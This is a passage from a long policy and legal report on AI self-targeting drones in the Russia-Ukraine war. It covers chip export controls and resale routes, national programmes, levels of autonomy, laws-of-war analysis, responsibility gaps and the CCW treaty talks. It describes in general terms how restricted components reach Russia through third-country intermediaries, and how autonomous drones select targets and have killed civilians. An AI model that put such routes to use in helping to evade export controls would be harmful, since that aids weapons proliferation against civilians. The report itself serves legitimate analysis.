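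The resale explanation is plausible, though some modules may not have been "pre-owned". Markings on the missile's processor show it was packaged in October 2025, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. A chip that new can't have spent long with its first owner, which suggests that someone bought new modules to resell them. HotHardware adds that US rules strictly control data-centre chips but don't typically bar off-the-shelf sales of low-power modules to startups, laboratories and hobbyists worldwide. An intermediary in a third country can therefore buy one legally and break the rules only by sending it on to Russia.

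CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems. US companies accounted for 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors, while Chinese companies supplied less than 9 percent of the total. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that most of the V2U drone's foreign parts were Chinese. The two findings are compatible because CSIS counted only AI-related parts and sorted them by the company's home country, whereas a drone also needs motors, batteries and circuit boards.

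### Could limits on chips, software or data work?

Export controls can raise prices even when they don't stop supply. If they tripled the price of a $249 module, a $35,000 drone would cost only 1.4 percent more, but the price of an FPV drone with the module would rise by two thirds, from $749 to $1,247. Controls would therefore cause the largest percentage increases for the cheapest drones, which armies use in the greatest numbers.

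If controls restricted the better computer modules, manufacturers could use weaker ones. These usually run a smaller detector that recognises less, so an army willing to tolerate many errors might field just as many self-targeting drones, which would choose targets less reliably. The controls would therefore slow careful users more than careless ones. Tracing serial numbers to the first buyer and penalising resellers seems more useful than banning a product that delivery companies and students also buy. More than 3 million developers use Nvidia's robotics software, so even tens of thousands of diverted modules a year would be hard to spot among ordinary sales.

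Limits on software look even weaker, because anyone can download capable object detectors and nobody can recall the copies. CSIS finds that Russia builds government and military applications on openly released Western and Chinese language models. Those models are much larger than the detectors on cheap drones, but they also can't be recalled once released.

Training data is the most promising of the three to restrict, at least against newcomers. Developers told Euromaidan Press that finding, sorting and labelling good footage can be one of the most expensive parts of the work. Ukraine has an advantage because its Delta battlefield system collects video from many units, but Ukraine also shares data with allies through the Brave1 Dataroom project (AsiaOne).

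A country at war produces its own data. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, cited by Kryzhanivska, argues that Russia uses its daytime attacks on Kyiv to calibrate guidance and learns the results from videos that residents post. This is his inference, and Russia has other reasons to bomb Kyiv. Simulators can also fill some gaps in the data. Restricting battlefield footage does little to protect civilians, since there are already plenty of public photographs of buses, cars and fuel tanks to train on.

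### Programmes in other countries and armed groups

Government plans are much larger than confirmed deliveries of autonomous drones:

- **Russia.** A draft strategy aims for about 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, according to CSIS. President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million in the past year, so the strategy's target must leave out most small drones. Volodymyr Zelenskyy says captured documents show $12 billion for jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).
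- **Ukraine.** Factories make about 300 long-range drones a day, and the plan is 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Neither figure shows how many can recognise a target.
- **United States.** The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reported in 2025 that a US plan to deploy thousands of inexpensive drones had so far fallen short.
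- **China.** It showed AI-powered drones at its military parade in September 2025. A parade demonstrates that a government wants others to see a weapon, and little about whether the weapon works.
- **Czech Republic.** The company LPP Holding had delivered hundreds of drones to Ukraine by 2025 that fly without a satellite connection. This is a smaller number than the others, but it counts deliveries.

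There is less evidence about armed groups. Pilots still fly Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones, and the best-known reports of self-targeting drones, including those from Libya and Zaporizhzhia, all concern government forces. Price is no longer much of an obstacle for armed groups, but they still need engineering skill, suitable data and opportunities to test, though a group that doesn't care whom it hits needs less of each.

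### How common each level of autonomy is

Reuters reported in June 2026 that pilots still flew most drones. The table separates what companies and governments have announced or delivered from what crews have used in combat.

| What the software does | Announced or delivered | Reported combat use |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a target the pilot chose | More than 200 Ukrainian firms developing AI drones, and more than 70 AI and vision systems in frontline use | Common, including most strikes by over 10,000 Hornets in three months |
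| Navigates by camera | Hundreds of Czech drones delivered | Russian Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones, as well as Ukrainian ones |
| Chooses the final target | Russia extending the software to Gerbera drones | V2U and Molniya, with no reliable total |
| Divides different targets among a large group | Ukrainian software advertised for up to 690 drones | Groups of three to eight, with people setting the task |

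The third row is the hardest to fill in. In June 2025, ISW relayed reports that Russia was testing swarm drones, launching 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six. If the two armies together launched 5,000 drones a day, 50 would be 1 percent. By August 2026, according to Beskrestnov, Russia was extensively deploying Molniya and Geran drones that recognise targets and guide themselves at the end of the flight. The December report on Kyiv says Russia increasingly uses AI target detection there. Neither source gives a count. A jet-powered drone killed at least four people at a Kyiv shopping centre on 3 December, but the report doesn't establish that software selected the building.

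Experts disagreed about whether fully autonomous armed drones existed. In April 2026 CSIS judged that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", the V2U, because intercepted examples had no equipment that would let an operator control them. The same month Kateryna Stepanenko of ISW told Euromaidan Press that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". The disagreement was partly over definitions, since several of the people Euromaidan Press interviewed counted only systems that work reliably and at scale. It was also partly about hardware. A 2025 description of a swarm drone that seems to be the V2U mentions a mobile-phone modem that could have carried an operator's commands, so some versions may have had a pilot available while others did not.

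### How the forecasts have held up

ISW was right in June 2025 to call talk of an immediate AI drone revolution premature, but lock-on guidance has since become routine on some types of drone. Its narrower prediction, that AI drones would not replace masses of ordinary FPV drones over the following months, has held up well.

Zaluzhnyi predicted that by 2027 "human involvement will be fully or partially removed" from control and from decisions about engaging targets. Partial removal is enough to fulfil this prediction. The self-targeting Molniya arguably fulfilled it in 2026, and lock-on guidance had already removed part of the human role in control. If he meant that software would make most decisions to strike, nothing published so far suggests that this will happen by the start of 2027.

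Developers have been more optimistic than the evidence supports. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, said there could be thousands of fully automated interceptors by the end of 2026 (BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). With less than a month left, an operator still picks the target in the best-documented systems. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones as plausible within a few years. Given Russian production, hundreds could be in use sooner if commanders want them.

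### Why piloted drones may last

Viktor Sakharchuk of the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics told Euromaidan Press that large-scale use of AI guidance began in March 2024, but that soldiers' interest had collapsed by June, after another firm sold cheap kits without training and units found that the kits didn't work. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, said fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. Vivdych reported that Ukraine's National Guard has also come to rely mainly on fibre-optic drones.

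Fibre-optic control prevents jamming, but each drone still needs a pilot, and cost and range still limit its use. Near the front, where Ukrainian and Russian soldiers may be a few hundred metres apart, a pilot's ability to tell them apart matters a great deal. Lyuba Shipovich of Dignitas said in 2025 that crews generally avoided AI targeting there and that it worked best 40 to 120 km away, against fixed, valuable targets such as radars.

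Self-targeting will therefore probably spread fastest on drones that fly beyond the reach of a cable and are expensive enough to justify a better computer. At those distances an army runs little risk of hitting its own troops, so it has less self-interested reason to keep a pilot. Civilians on the other side are the most exposed to mistakes there.

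## The laws of war, responsibility and the moral dispute

The laws of war apply to a self-targeting drone as they do to a rifle or an artillery shell. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that states agree on this but disagree about how the rules apply. Many of those disagreements predate autonomous weapons.

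Three rules matter most. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm. A pilot who marks a truck can apply these rules to that truck, but if a drone selects objects by visual class within a set area, the commander has to apply them before launch, without knowing which object the drone will pick.

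The International Committee of the Red Cross argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. It says the commander must then ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. Other lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. Read literally, the standard is also too demanding, because no army can guarantee where every shell will land. But even a commander who only has to act reasonably needs to know what the software might hit.

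### Distinction

An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. Tanks, military radars and warships normally qualify by their nature. A hotel qualifies only while troops are staying there, or if its location or intended use gives it military value.

Selecting targets by class works best for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because they remain military objects after the weapon is launched. Wood and colleagues list precedents among older weapons that select their own targets, including the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy, which home in on radars.

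Selecting targets by class works badly for objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A drone that recognized buses perfectly would still attack it. Propane tanks at a gas station raise the same problem. They are civilian objects unless, for example, an army draws fuel there, and a picture of the tanks doesn't show who uses the fuel.

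The ICRC wrote in March 2026 that armies typically used autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. If Ukrainian officials have described the Molniya's code correctly, the drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 fell outside that practice.

People are the hardest targets to classify. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it. Even a white flag has no agreed meaning. The ICRC cites research finding that Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. Developers training a system to recognise surrender would therefore have to decide a question on which states disagree.

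The law also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that an army could break this rule by sending large numbers of drones against people if the drones can't recognise surrender or wounds. Artillery shells can't recognise them either, but gunners can stop firing when they learn that a position has surrendered, whereas drones without a communications link keep searching for the people who are left.

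The table applies the rules to five possible orders.

| Order | What the limits achieve | What remains unknown | Could it be lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks in empty countryside, within ten minutes | Target type is stable and civilians are unlikely | Whether a crew has surrendered | Probably, with a well-tested detector |
| Tanks anywhere in a town, within an hour | Target type is stable | Who is near each tank | Doubtful |
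| Trucks on a supply road | The search stays on a road the army uses | What each truck carries | Only if civilians can't use the road |
| Propane tanks at one gas station | The drone should not search elsewhere | Whether an army uses the station, and who is there | Only with current evidence about that station |
| People in a stretch of trenches | Civilians are unlikely | Who is wounded or surrendering | Very doubtful |

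### Proportionality

An object detector does not weigh a tank's military value against the lives of the people next to it, so the commander has to do this in advance for every place where the drone might find a tank.

Suppose a district contains ten tanks, nine in fields and one beside an apartment building, where a strike would kill ten residents. A commander might accept an average of one civilian death per tank, but all ten deaths would come from the strike that is hardest to justify. Several states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, say that commanders should judge military advantage across an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes with a common purpose, such as destroying the radars of one air-defence system. Otherwise, it says, commanders must judge each strike separately.

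Limiting where the drone may attack can solve this problem. If planners exclude everything within a few hundred metres of housing, the drone can attack only the nine tanks in the fields, provided its navigation works. Software that blocks an attack when it detects people would help less, because the residents are indoors.

### Precautions

Attackers must cancel or suspend a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a drone has no link to its crew, the crew can't learn this from it after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves, and that an army can't use the limits of the weapon it chose to excuse a missing precaution. If a piloted drone could do the same job and let someone abort the strike, the law may require the army to use it.

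This argument is awkward for Russia in Zaporizhzhia. The city is close enough to the front that piloted drones on fibre-optic cables might have reached at least part of it. A Russian commander could reply that the cable would snag on buildings or that its weight would leave the drone able to carry too little explosive. That reply could succeed, because the legal meaning of "feasible" allows for military considerations, but only if the commander had compared the options before launch.

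The same rule gives commanders a reason to prefer a drone with a working stop command where a cable cannot reach. The ICRC says that weapons nobody can supervise must destroy or disable themselves, and must have a backup that switches them off once they no longer serve their purpose.

### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons and decide whether international law would prohibit their use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore reject a drone or approve it with conditions, such as use only against tanks and away from towns.

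The Protocol binds Russia, Ukraine and more than 170 other states. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out Article 36 reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Most states keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough they are.

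Goussac and Liivoja (2026) explain in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* why machine learning makes the legal review of weapons harder. A reviewer needs to foresee a weapon's effects in normal use, but a detector's performance can fall when conditions differ from its training data. The company that made the software often holds the test results and may treat them as trade secrets. Armies also keep updating and retraining the software after the review.

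Lawyers disagree about which updates to a weapon require a new legal review. Buchan would require one only for a "material change". Making a drone lighter would not count, but modifying defensive network software so that it can attack an enemy's network would. The ICRC requires a new review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks for guidance in the review of cyber weapons, which also evolve.

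The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario from a US military law symposium in May 2025. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the software no longer recognises them, and engineers need to update it within hours. An army could argue that nothing material has changed under Buchan's test, because the weapon still attacks tanks. But retraining can introduce errors elsewhere, as it did when Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors for darkness. A model that has learned to recognise a tank under clutter might also mistake a civilian car with luggage piled on its roof for a tank. The ICRC's test would cover this change, but Buchan's might not.

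Under the stricter test, lawyers would face about 3,640 reviews a year if each of Ukraine's 70 or so AI and vision systems at the front were updated weekly. The two US Army lawyers who described the tyre scenario propose letting unit legal advisers do preliminary reviews, or letting regional commands approve changes to systems that headquarters has already reviewed. Buchan doubts that commanders and their advisers would always have the technical knowledge to do this.

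The two positions could be combined if headquarters approved a base model, a fixed set of test images and a maximum false-alarm rate. A unit could then install any update that passed the test. New target classes, new kinds of terrain or the removal of the pilot's approval would require a full review. Someone would still have to keep adding images to the test, including cars with luggage on the roof.

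A good review also can't settle how much human involvement the law should require. Goussac and Liivoja point out that a national review only applies existing rules, while states have to answer that question by agreement.

### Who could be responsible

Several people and institutions could be responsible for the same unlawful strike, on different legal grounds.

| Who | Possible basis | Main difficulty |
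|---|---|---|
| Commander who ordered the strike | A war crime, such as intentionally attacking civilians | Proving what the commander knew about the software |
| Operator who launched the drone | The same crimes, for the operator's own part | The operator may know little about the target or software |
| Senior officers | Failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates | A person must have committed the crime, and a drone is not a person |
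| Developer | Knowingly helping a crime, or a civil claim for a defective product | Distance from the strike, and secrecy |
| State | Unlawful acts by its armed forces | Finding a court with jurisdiction, or making the state pay |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that states in the CCW have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. This principle rules out blaming the drone but doesn't establish which person is guilty.

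### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some lawyers argue that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", in which a strike kills civilians unlawfully and no one is guilty. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, which a machine doesn't have, and the people involved may not have intended or foreseen that strike. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) applies the argument to the deaths in Zaporizhzhia and asks who intended them, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

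The usual reply is that someone always decides to launch. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the laws of war, argued in 2013 that whoever deploys an autonomous weapon remains responsible for the attack. *Warfare* partly agrees, because today's systems are still tools that a person chooses to use, but adds that it may seem unfair to blame that person for something unpredictable.

The Zaporizhzhia strike is a poor example of the gap because people chose the gas station, and intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime whatever the weapon. If the station had no military use and the planners knew this, prosecutors could charge them for choosing it without showing that they intended the three deaths. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also describes machine learning weapons as adapting in real time, but nothing public suggests that the Molniya's detector learns in flight, and a fixed model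 is easier to test.

A freak accident isn't a good example either. If a commander sends a well-tested drone after tanks in an empty area and it hits a bus nobody could have expected there, probably no one has committed a crime. The same is true when a shell goes astray despite proper care.

The responsibility gap is more convincing for commanders who knowingly accept a moderate error rate. Suppose 5 percent of a drone's strikes hit a civilian object. A commander who launches one drone expects a lawful hit, but with 100 drones the commander can be more than 99 percent sure that at least one will hit a civilian object, if the errors are independent. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the intent must relate to a specific attack. A court might therefore find that the commander took a risk with each drone but lacked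 the required knowledge for any of them.

The knowledge needed to foresee a mistaken strike may also be split between people. The developer may know the false-alarm rate but not where the drone will fly, while the unit knows the place but has never seen the test results. Each can then truthfully say that they did not foresee the strike. Armies could reduce this problem by requiring one named officer to receive the test results, approve the area and sign for both.

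Civil liability is harder to escape because, as Blycha and colleagues explain, foreseeability usually concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. A company that knows its detector sometimes mistakes vans for military trucks would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the same mistake with a particular van. For states, the responsibility gap largely disappears, because they are responsible for unlawful acts by their armed forces whether or not prosecutors can prove an individual's intent. Enforcing that responsibility is difficult. The Council of Europe has kept a register of damage from Russia's invasion of Ukraine since 2023, but registering a claim does not force Russia to pay it.

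### Strikes that leave no record

Even clear rules on responsibility are of little use if nobody can establish what happened. Small Wars Journal notes that drones without a link to an operator provide no video or operator logs, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Without these records, the army that launched a drone also can't investigate its own mistakes or correct the software.

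Onboard logging could restore some of this evidence. The most useful record is also the easiest to keep, because the crew can store it before takeoff. It would list the software version, target classes, confidence threshold, search area, time limit and the name of the officer who approved them. This file would survive the explosion and document the decisions for which a commander is responsible. If the crew also sent a digital fingerprint of the file to another office, investigators could detect later changes.

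The drone would have to record the rest in flight, including its position, the image in which it selected the target, and the class and score it assigned. The explosion usually destroys the computer, so the drone would need protected memory or a way to transmit the data first. At 2.5 megabits per second, one 100-kilobyte image takes about a third of a second to send. Jamming could block the transmission, and a crew keeping radio silence to avoid detection would not want to break it just before impact.

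An army also has reasons not to keep such logs, since they could help the enemy or incriminate its own officers. Even when everyone cooperates, a log can show that the software classed a truck as military with a score of 0.8, but not what the truck was carrying.

### Does a machine's decision to kill violate dignity?

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, anyone who kills a person owes that person at least a moment of human judgement. Software that matches an outline to a class does not provide that judgement, so the killing is wrong even if the target is lawful. ICRC (2021) also raised ethical concerns about losing human judgement in the use of force. In September 2026, after the reports from Ukraine, UN human rights chief Volker Türk called for an urgent ban on weapons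 that can kill without human involvement, AFP reported.

The main objection to Heyns's argument is that soldiers already kill people in war without considering them individually. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it. Heyns's supporters can answer that the gunner at least decides to attack that trench at that moment, but a commander who sends a drone to the same trench also makes a decision. The difference is clearer when a drone searches a wide area for people over a long period.

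The argument applies much less to drones that attack only equipment. Lundgren and Wood note that these drones may still kill by design, since they destroy crewed vehicles, but consider the moral questions simpler because the target is a piece of equipment.

The dignity argument applies even to a perfectly accurate weapon, because its victims would still receive no consideration. Evidence about human operators is more relevant to the argument than evidence about accuracy. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. If pilots routinely approve a marked target within two seconds, their victims receive little more consideration than they would from a drone. That weakens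 the argument's contrast between human and machine decisions, though it is also a reason to give pilots more time.

### Does cheap autonomy make mass killing easier?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long warned that a small group could launch autonomous weapons in enormous numbers, because the weapons don't each need an operator. The ICRC adds that governments could use these weapons in policing and that armed groups or criminals could acquire them.

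Mass killings with much simpler weapons, such as machetes, have usually needed many participants, some of whom refused or later testified. Autonomy could make many of those participants unnecessary. Ukraine would need about 1,200 crews to fly the FPV drones it produces each day, but about 120 would be enough if each crew only launched drones and could launch 100 a day.

So far, the evidence for this danger is mostly about what is possible. The warning would be much more concrete if an armed group used such drones against people, or if a single crew launched hundreds in a day.

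### Could a drone that looks first harm fewer civilians?

The United States told the CCW's expert group in 2018 that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might eventually behave better than soldiers, partly because they don't have to shoot first to protect themselves. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) report in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that supporters promise more accurate operations and better compliance with the laws of war.

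Whether self-targeting drones reduce harm to bystanders depends on which weapon they replace. Suppose artillery needs 30 shells to destroy a vehicle, and each shell has a 1 in 200 chance of harming a bystander. The expected harm is 0.15 bystanders per vehicle. If self-targeting drones need three launches to destroy the same vehicle, they are safer than artillery as long as they harm fewer than one bystander per 20 launches. If piloted drones need only two launches, each with a 1 in 100 chance of harming a bystander, their expected harm is 0.02 bystanders per vehicle. To be safer than piloted drones, the self-targeting drones would have to harm fewer than one bystander per 150 launches. Self-targeting drones that harmed one bystander per 50 launches would be safer for bystanders than the artillery but less safe than the piloted drones.

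These numbers are invented because no army has published real ones. A fair test would compare weapons used against similar targets in similar places and count the civilians harmed, but this requires strike records, which these drones often don't leave. *Warfare* suggests that autonomous weapons may be more transparent than soldiers, citing research which found that up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had killed an innocent person. A drone that destroys its own log would not have this advantage.

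### Can a country under invasion refuse such weapons?

Hoskins told UNITED24 Media, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." This is plausible as a prediction, since Ukraine's president signed a decree in June 2025 to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

The moral argument that Ukraine's self-defence justifies self-targeting drones is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Such drones could spare pilots whom Russian units hunt, and a Ukrainian defeat would also expose civilians to harm. But the laws of war bind the invader and the defender equally. Russia also claims to be defending itself, so an exemption for self-defence would soon cover everyone. The laws already account for military need in their rules on proportionality and feasible precautions.

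Military need would justify a self-targeting drone only where a safer weapon could not do the job. The case is strongest for interceptors and long-range strikes on radars. It is weaker near the front, where fibre-optic drones often work. Ukraine reportedly tried ten self-targeting quadcopters there and did not adopt them. In occupied territory, many of the civilians a Ukrainian drone could hit by mistake are Ukrainian citizens.

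## National rules and the negotiations for a treaty

The laws of war don't specify how much a person must do before a machine strikes, so governments have answered that question separately. The United States has a detailed public policy, while Ukraine, Russia and China rely mostly on shorter statements. In September 2026 the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, but in November states put off deciding whether the rules that follow from it will be binding.

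### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2023 version, which Sari (2026) still cites, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. US officials have told the CCW group that the appropriate level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise it before launch. A commander who sends a self-targeting drone to an airfield with no civilians nearby could therefore comply without being able to stop the drone. The directive also expects operators to understand what the weapon can and can't do, so a pilot who approves every target without knowing how often the software is wrong might not comply.

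In the United States, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before the military fields it. They check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will break off or ask for instructions if it can't. They also check that it has been tested under realistic conditions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent, but lawyers still have to review the weapon.

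Many cheap drones would not need the senior review. An FPV drone with lock-on guidance is exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon if it has no mode for selecting its own targets. A software update that added such a mode would end the exemption, even if pilots never used the mode. Interceptors are exempt if an operator supervises them, they attack only equipment, and they defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks. A network of interceptors that protects a whole city fits that description less easily.

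The directive is internal policy, not law. The Pentagon has to tell Congress if it changes the directive but doesn't need Congress's consent, and it conducts the reviews in private. Other governments therefore can't treat the directive as a lasting promise or check how strictly officials apply it.

### What Ukraine forbids

Press accounts differ on what Ukraine prohibits. Some describe a ban on AI in the final stage of an attack, others a ban on fully autonomous attacks on people. The first can't be literally true, because Ukrainian crews routinely use lock-on guidance, which is software that works in the final stage. The defence ministry says that the final decision remains with a human. That is compatible with lock-on guidance if "final decision" means the choice of target.

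The ministry's formula makes no exception for equipment. Read strictly, it forbids a drone from selecting either a radar or a soldier by itself, while a ban limited to people would allow the attack on the radar. Mykhailo Fedorov's account of self-targeting tests in Crimea fits the narrower ban better if those drones looked only for equipment. But a government can test a weapon that it doesn't yet let its forces use, so the tests don't establish what the rule is. Both versions would forbid the reported attack by ten quadcopters on whatever they found.

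A ban on autonomous attacks on people would also need to specify whether it covers crewed vehicles, because an attack on equipment such as a tank may kill its crew.

### Russia's and China's positions

Russia opposes new rules. At a meeting in September 2026 to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or bans. He called human control important for obeying the law but said that states should choose its "specific forms and methods". The statement is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a speech-recognition transcript, so individual words may be wrong.

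On this view, Russia could say that its planners controlled the drones over Zaporizhzhia by choosing a gas station and loading a list of targets. Other states could still accuse it of attacking a civilian object, but they would have no agreed standard for arguing that the control itself was too weak.

Russia has also tried to limit criticism inside the talks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Russia accepted the procedure for the expert group's last session on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would not accuse states, and said its agreement would lapse if they did.

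China's delegate told the September meeting that China supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW and wanted a new mandate that everyone could accept. China's 2022 working paper for the expert group separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It defined an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that take it beyond what people expected.

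If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable under China's definition, hardly any cheap drone qualifies. The Molniya is lethal and apparently had no pilot who could stop it, but no public evidence suggests that its software learns during flight. China can therefore support a ban on the weapons it calls unacceptable and still develop most self-targeting drones.

### How the expert group reached a text

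States began discussing autonomous weapons in the CCW in 2014. In 2023 they gave the expert group three years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The mandate, reproduced in a decision by the United Nations (2025), required the group to adopt its report by consensus. A single objection can therefore block an agreement, and Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, identifies the veto this gives individual great powers as a central obstacle.

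Support for moving to negotiations grew during those three years. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number of states had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 CCW parties among them, which is just over half of the CCW's 128 parties and far short of consensus.

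The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked states to agree on a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in March that states would realistically miss that deadline, ThePrint reported. The group met formally for 30 days over the three years and adopted its report on 4 September.

### What the adopted text covers

The report describes the weapons by what they can do. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated his reading of this description for the record a few hours before the group adopted it. He said that what engineers designed a weapon to do is irrelevant, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals to look at purpose or primary function.

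In den Bosch also explained that the description covers a weapon if people set only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects in that class to attack. The description treats a "specific group of targets" differently. He said this phrase meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack had chosen themselves, such as a particular military formation. No delegation objected at that meeting, which gives his reading some weight, though future negotiators could change it.

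The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The July draft would ban the use of an autonomous weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the laws of war require. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Earlier drafts included the limit on targets, but the July draft included neither proposal.

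The text became weaker before the group adopted it. Austria told the September meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations, that important paragraphs had been deleted, and that a few delegations had introduced several fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed missing elements, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, and the technical details of testing. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to work out when a modified weapon should have a new review. These are among the most important omissions for drones whose software may change every week.

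Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The states that agreed to the text disagreed about its purpose. Türkiye accepted it only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, and said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

### "Control and human judgment"

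Delegations spent much of the last session debating the order of a few words. The chair proposed changing "human judgment and control", the phrase in earlier drafts, to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that a person has to control the weapon continuously. Britain argued that control also includes non-human measures, such as limits built into the weapon, as long as human judgment governs how armed forces apply the law.

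Human Rights Watch had asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgement" and "control". A drone that has lost its link to its operator illustrates the concern. A timer that switches the drone off after ten minutes is a form of control, but no person exercises judgement when the timer runs out. If the timer counts as control and the commander exercised judgement before launch, the attack meets the wording even if no one is watching it.

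Ireland had proposed a stricter wording, under which people would remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The ICRC took a position between the two, telling the group that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander could control the effects by restricting the area, the duration and the type of target. This would allow some drones without a link to an operator, though the commander would still need to know the detector's error rate.

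The July draft also listed practical measures. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), they included oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements, a guarantee that only a human can change the targets or mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon. Delegations disagreed about whether such measures were compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum and noted that they set no maximum area or duration. Canada said they were neither existing obligations nor a list that states had to follow in full. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options.

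According to Italy's summary of the adopted version, people exercise control "directly or indirectly". Like "meaningful human command", the phrase is so broad that almost any commander could claim to meet it.

### Applying the text to three kinds of drone

The table applies the description, as In den Bosch explained it, to lock-on guidance, target selection inside a programmed area, and automated interception.

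| Drone and order | Who determines the target | Does the description cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that can only follow the truck a pilot marked | Pilot | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any truck | Software, within a class | Yes |
| Drone sent to attack one of five trucks that planners have already identified | Planners choose the group, software chooses the truck | Arguably not |
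| Interceptor whose operator confirms each Shahed | Operator | No |
| Interceptor that attacks any Shahed entering a zone | Software, within a class | Only if the words about loss of life apply |

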